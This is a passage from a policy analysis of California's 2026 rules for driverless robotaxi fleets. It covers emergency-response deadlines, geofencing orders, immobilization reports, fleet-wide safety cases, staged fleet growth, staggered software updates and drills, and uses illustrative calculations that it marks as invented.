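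Waymo's cars each average eight miles an hour over a 24-hour day. At that rate, ten cars would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 26 days. An average human driver would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without a police-reportable crash, based on the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues measured. Finishing the phase without a crash is therefore weak evidence that a system is good, although the mileage can expose a poor one. A test of ten cars also reveals little about a fleet of a thousand.

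The manufacturer must also describe a safety case, which under the California DMV's definition must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury". The last phrase matters for fleets because a robotaxi that delays an ambulance could make a patient's injury worse without touching anyone.

The definition nevertheless concerns the driving system, which may not include the dispatch software that sends cars to the same street. The January 2026 draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) excluded trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints from the driving task. Under that wording, a safety case could cover the whole driving task without mentioning dispatch.

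An operator's description of how it will use its cars "may include" the expected number, but does not have to. The changes that need a new approval are new areas, road types and vehicle models, a different level of automation, the removal of a restriction, a rise in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour, and different days or hours of service. Fleet growth is not on the list. An operator that adds Sunday service therefore has to update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles, but it can grow from 500 cars to 5,000 in the same area without doing either.

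California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so manufacturers may choose their methods but must say which ones they used. They describe how their evidence supports the safety case but do not have to submit all of it, because there can be a lot of it and it can be highly technical. The department can consult outside experts. This is practical, but a reviewer who sees only a summary of a simulation cannot check how often the simulated cars requested help.

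Draft wording also called for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. The adopted definition leaves them out. For a fleet, such an indicator might be the longest wait for remote help each day.

### The emergency line and the two-minute order

The adopted text allows police to issue notices of noncompliance for driverless cars from 1 July 2026, but the California State Assembly paper gives the date as 1 January. The notices carry no specified penalty. The adopted text and Digital Policy Alert both give 1 July as the start date for the emergency-response rules.

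Operators of driverless cars must now answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and staff must be able to immobilise it, move it as directed or let an official move it. Officials standing beside a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through its two-way voice link.

This need not take many people. If five-minute calls arrived independently at about six an hour, the rate during the December power cut, three people on duty could answer more than 98% of them immediately. More calls would come at once in a real emergency, so an operator would want some extra staff in reserve.

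The rule sets no deadline for moving the car after someone answers, and no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote assistant. The safety case must describe response times and the average and maximum communication delays, but the department sets no limit on them. An operator could therefore answer every dispatcher in ten seconds while hundreds of its cars queued for remote assistance.

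Emergency officials can also send a *geofencing message* that identifies an area for the cars to leave or avoid. The operator must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. An earlier draft prohibited operation in the area, but the California DMV says it changed this after commenters objected that the prohibition went beyond the statute. In its press announcement, the department still says that cars inside the area must leave and no more may enter.

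The difference matters when streets are full. Suppose 80 robotaxis are inside the area and 20 a minute can leave. If the operator uses its full two minutes, the last car leaves six minutes after the message, or later if traffic is blocked. The operator has met the deadline either way, so a city should also measure the time until the last car has left.

Even a few driverless cars can make an emergency scene more dangerous. SFMTA describes a crash near a motorway ramp where people were injured inside an overturned vehicle and as many as five or six driverless cars were lined up nearby. Firefighters could not quickly confirm from outside that each car would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. A test with one robotaxi at a staged crash would not measure how long it takes to secure six.

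### Cutting a fleet and counting its stops

Until 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut to Cruise's fleet. It can now order a company to run fewer cars in an area, shrink its ODD, shorten its hours or put a person in each car. It can impose these limits immediately if it finds an *imminent hazard*, which requires a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured or that a severe injury will get worse. A blocked fire station might qualify, but a long traffic jam probably would not unless it held up emergency vehicles.

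The California DMV lifts a restriction once the manufacturer convinces it that the problem is fixed. To judge whether it is, the department needs records of that kind of failure. The new quarterly immobilization reports give the time, place and duration of each immobilization, but only for cars that someone had to retrieve or drive.

California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) has a code for cases involving several cars, but limits it to cars from one manufacturer that are immobilised at the same time and block a lane within 50 metres of each other. The code would cover four cars stuck in one junction but not a hundred cars that lose their connection on a hundred different blocks, which is the larger failure. The department can find that failure by sorting the reports by time, so it should not rely on the code alone.

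The form is also ambiguous. It lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way to remove a car, but the legal definition requires retrieval or a human driver. Two operators could therefore report very different totals for the same events.

The California DMV says the first report covers the first full calendar quarter after the rules took effect. If they took effect when they were adopted in April, that quarter began on 1 July, and the report should include any robotaxi that crews retrieved from a traffic lane during San Francisco's Independence Day jam.

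### The utilities commission and the city

Inside Global Tech points out that the DMV's rules do not change the utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies. The commission could therefore set its own conditions on stoppages. Waymo argued that the power cut raised no issue for the commission's rulemaking, partly because the company had already identified improvements.

Waymo also opposed a proposal that companies submit a new attestation when they change their ODD in ways that affect passenger safety. The commission introduced the attestation requirement so that a fleet would gain experience on Californian roads before carrying passengers. Waymo argues that this reason does not apply to a company that already operates there. The argument is persuasive if a new district resembles the old one and the cars rarely meet, but less so if the fleet has become several times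 denser, because experience with few cars may not carry over.

Cities have less power than either state agency. Before deployment, the manufacturer must notify local authorities of the ODD, the roads, the starting date and the hours of service, but it does not have to give the number of cars. During the December power cut, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company remove its robotaxis from the streets. A city would depend less on such a call if it knew how many cars to expect and had agreed in advance when the company would remove them.

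### A claim about the whole fleet

Two methods can help with writing the safety case that these rules leave open. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no numerical pass marks. SACE, guidance from the University of York, starts with the conditions in which a system will operate, identifies hazardous situations, and derives safety requirements from them. It also covers what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions. Both are easier to apply to a fleet if the "system" includes dispatch, servers and remote staff as well as the cars.

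The hypothetical operator with 1,000 cars and 24 remote assistants could make this top claim:

*With up to 1,000 cars in this city, ten or more will block traffic lanes in one district for over ten minutes at the same time no more than once in two years.*

The claim also applies when the fleet leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Otherwise it would not cover a citywide power cut, however many cars stopped. Emergency vehicles need a separate claim, because a single car can block an ambulance.

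The once-in-two-years limit is a judgement about acceptable disruption, so a public authority should set it. The operator then has to show that the causes together stay within it. All the event rates and probabilities in the next table are invented. The last column gives the number of events that would have to be simulated without a failure to support each probability with 95% confidence.

| Cause | Events a year | Chance of a large stoppage in each | Large stoppages a year | Clean runs needed |
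|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 59 |
| Loss of the mobile network | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 29 |
| Faulty update, map or command | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 14 |
| Large crowd or street closure | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 299 |
| Standoff that traps other cars | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 598 |
| All causes | | | 0.5 | |

The frequent causes need the most runs because the fleet must not fail in more than a tiny share of the cases where they occur. Faulty updates need few runs, but the estimate of one every two years is the least certain number in the table. If faulty updates came twice a year, they would cause 0.4 large stoppages a year instead of 0.1, and the total would rise to 0.8.

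### Five supporting claims

The operator can support the top claim with five narrower ones.

| Subject | Claim | Main evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No more than six of the fleet's cars are on one block in the same direction | Server records, traffic counts and simulation at full fleet size | Drivers and other fleets may change their routes in response |
| Deadlock | Cars that block one another are moving again within three minutes | Automated scenario search and trials on a closed site | Human drivers and other companies' cars can be part of the loop |
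| Shared causes | A bad update or command reaches at most 100 cars; after a power or network failure, each car can reach a stopping place alone | An inventory of what the cars share, and tests that disconnect them | The inventory may be incomplete |
| Remote staffing | Fewer than 1% of requests wait over 30 seconds, even with 80 cars among dark traffic lights | Request records and overload tests | The rate of requests in an emergency is uncertain |
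| Recovery | Cars that can still move leave the lane within ten minutes, and crews can collect the rest before ten block one district | Drills and retrieval records | Crews may be stuck in the same traffic |

The staffing claim shows how fragile such a case can be. Under the specimen ODD's assumptions, with 80 cars among dark traffic lights, the 24 assistants are busy 79% of the time. A standard queue calculation gives each request about a 0.1% chance of waiting more than 30 seconds. If those cars ask for help after two minutes of driving instead of three, the assistants are busy 98% of the time, and the claim almost certainly fails. An assessor should therefore spend more effort measuring the request rate than refining the queue model.

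The recovery claim depends on the claim about shared causes. If a fault stopped 100 cars, crews would have to collect about four at the retrieval rate of the December power cut. But if the cars had flat batteries, crews might have to collect all 100. The operator should keep separate retrieval figures for different causes.

The claims also have to hold when several causes occur at once. A crowd can overload the mobile network and close streets, and a power cut can knock out traffic lights and close a depot. The table of causes adds up separate events, so the operator needs additional runs for combinations like these. It could start with pairs of causes that have occurred together in past incidents.

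Each claim also needs an indicator that warns of trouble before the top claim fails. For the staffing claim, the indicator could be a day on which more than 1% of requests wait over 30 seconds. The operator would have to investigate any such day, even if no street was blocked.

### Growing in stages

To support a claim about 1,000 cars, the operator could begin with 500, then move to 750 and 1,000. Before each increase, the fleet would have to meet a set of conditions, called a *gate*.

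The operator needs a forecast to tell whether growth is causing new problems. If cars stop independently of one another, doubling the fleet should double the stops. Standoffs between two cars may grow faster, because the number of pairs that could meet rises roughly with the square of the fleet's size. The table below assumes that 500 cars have 40 lone stops and four standoffs a week.

| Cars in the same area | Lone stops a week | Standoffs a week |
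|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 4 |
| 750 | 60 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 16 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 100 |

Standoffs are a minor nuisance at 500 cars, but at 2,500 there are half as many standoffs as lone stops. Waymo also plans a fivefold increase in its national fleet, though the density of its cars may rise much less.

If the operator runs 750 cars for eight weeks and the forecast is 72 standoffs, 90 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A count that high should stop further growth until the engineers can explain it. Eight quiet weeks may not include a power cut, so the gate should also require a successful simulation at the next fleet size, enough trained remote staff for that size, and a live drill.

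California's rules would not require such a gate, since an operator needs no new approval just to add vehicles. The operator could adopt it voluntarily, or the utilities commission could make it a condition of service. Smaller fleets could grow in larger steps at first, since a fleet of 20 cars spread across a city is unlikely to have ten stuck in the same district.

A *density cap* limits how many cars may be in one place at a time. The DMV's power to reduce the "daily fleet" in an area is cruder, because a permitted fleet of 200 could still send 50 cars to the same concert. If two companies each allow themselves six cars on an 80-metre block, together they could fill a lane while both stay within their limits. So where several fleets operate, the city or state would have to set a shared cap.

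### Updates, alerts and drills

*Staggered updates* limit how many cars a faulty update can reach. An operator might install new software on ten cars, then 100, then the rest. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours of driving, ten cars driving for 24 hours have a 21% chance of revealing it, and 100 cars have a 91% chance. A fault that appears only at traffic lights that have gone dark would probably go undetected in both groups on an ordinary day. The operator has to test for such faults separately, however long it waits between groups.

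Staggering an update puts two versions of the software on the same streets. If the versions have different rules for yielding, cars running them can deadlock, as cars from different companies can. Updating one city at a time avoids this, but a bad update could then stop every car in that city. An operator that mixes versions in one city should first test them against each other.

California's rules could also discourage gradual updates to cars that the manufacturer does not own. The manufacturer must not let those cars drive themselves until they have installed the available updates. The California DMV applies this rule to updates that the manufacturer has fully validated and released. A staged release therefore seems possible, but the manufacturer would need to define clearly which cars each stage covers.

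Alerts should start the response before anyone notices a jam. The 1,000-car fleet normally sends about 33 requests for help in two minutes. The early limit in the specimen ODD is 60% of assistants busy, which corresponds to about 58 requests in two minutes. If requests arrive independently, they would exceed that limit by chance about once a month. That false-alarm rate is acceptable when the response is only to call in staff and keep parked cars parked. An alert that stopped the whole fleet would need a much higher limit.

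A drill can check whether these responses work. The DMV already requires manufacturers to describe how they test their incident plans, and mentions simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an emergency, which can reveal that nobody has authority to suspend the service, but it cannot show how long 80 cars take to leave a district. To measure that, the city could send a test geofencing message on a quiet night and record when the operator orders the cars out and when the last one leaves. The operator should use empty cars and keep the streets open so that the exercise does not cause a jam.

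### Cost, gaming and claims that nobody can test

The largest of these costs, extra remote assistants, may be affordable for a big fleet. If Waymo kept 35 more assistants on duty around the clock, 50% more than in February 2026, it would spend about $12 million a year at an assumed $40 an hour. That is about 67 cents a ride if spread over its Californian rides alone, at the September 2026 rate. A new company with 20 cars could not spread the cost of simulations and assessors over so many rides. Regulators could reasonably ask it for less, provided the requirements increase as it grows.

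*Gaming* is harder to prevent. If a regulator counts only stoppages longer than ten minutes, an operator could let cars creep forward after nine. It could also choose an easy week for its drill or classify a failed car as parked. Regulators could make this harder by using several thresholds and by checking reports against records the operator does not control, such as traffic cameras and bus positions. Penalties can also help deter gaming. Californian applicants sign their reports under penalty of perjury, and the California DMV can suspend a permit immediately for misrepresenting safety information. It revoked Cruise's permit in 2023 after claims that the company had paused a crash video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian.

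The most serious objection is that nobody can test the top claim directly. The fleet would need about six years without a large stoppage to show from operating records, with 95% confidence, that such stoppages happen no more than once in two years. By then it would have different software and probably many more cars. Records from six cities could shorten the wait to one year, but only if the cities were comparable and their failures had separate causes, which is unlikely if they all use the same software.

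A regulator could still reject a false claim much sooner. If the operator predicts that 80 cars can leave a district in six minutes and they take 20 in a drill, the regulator can tell that the case is wrong without waiting for an emergency. The supporting claims are useful mainly because they provide such testable predictions. A regulator should not approve a safety case without them, even if its top claim sounds precise.

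For the same reason, approval should lapse when the evidence no longer fits the fleet. California's deployment permits have no expiry date, although its testing permits run for two years. A fleet certificate could instead state the largest number of cars and the software versions it covers. Minor updates could go through a short retest, while a new rule for yielding, a large cut in remote staff, or growth beyond the stated number would require a new review.
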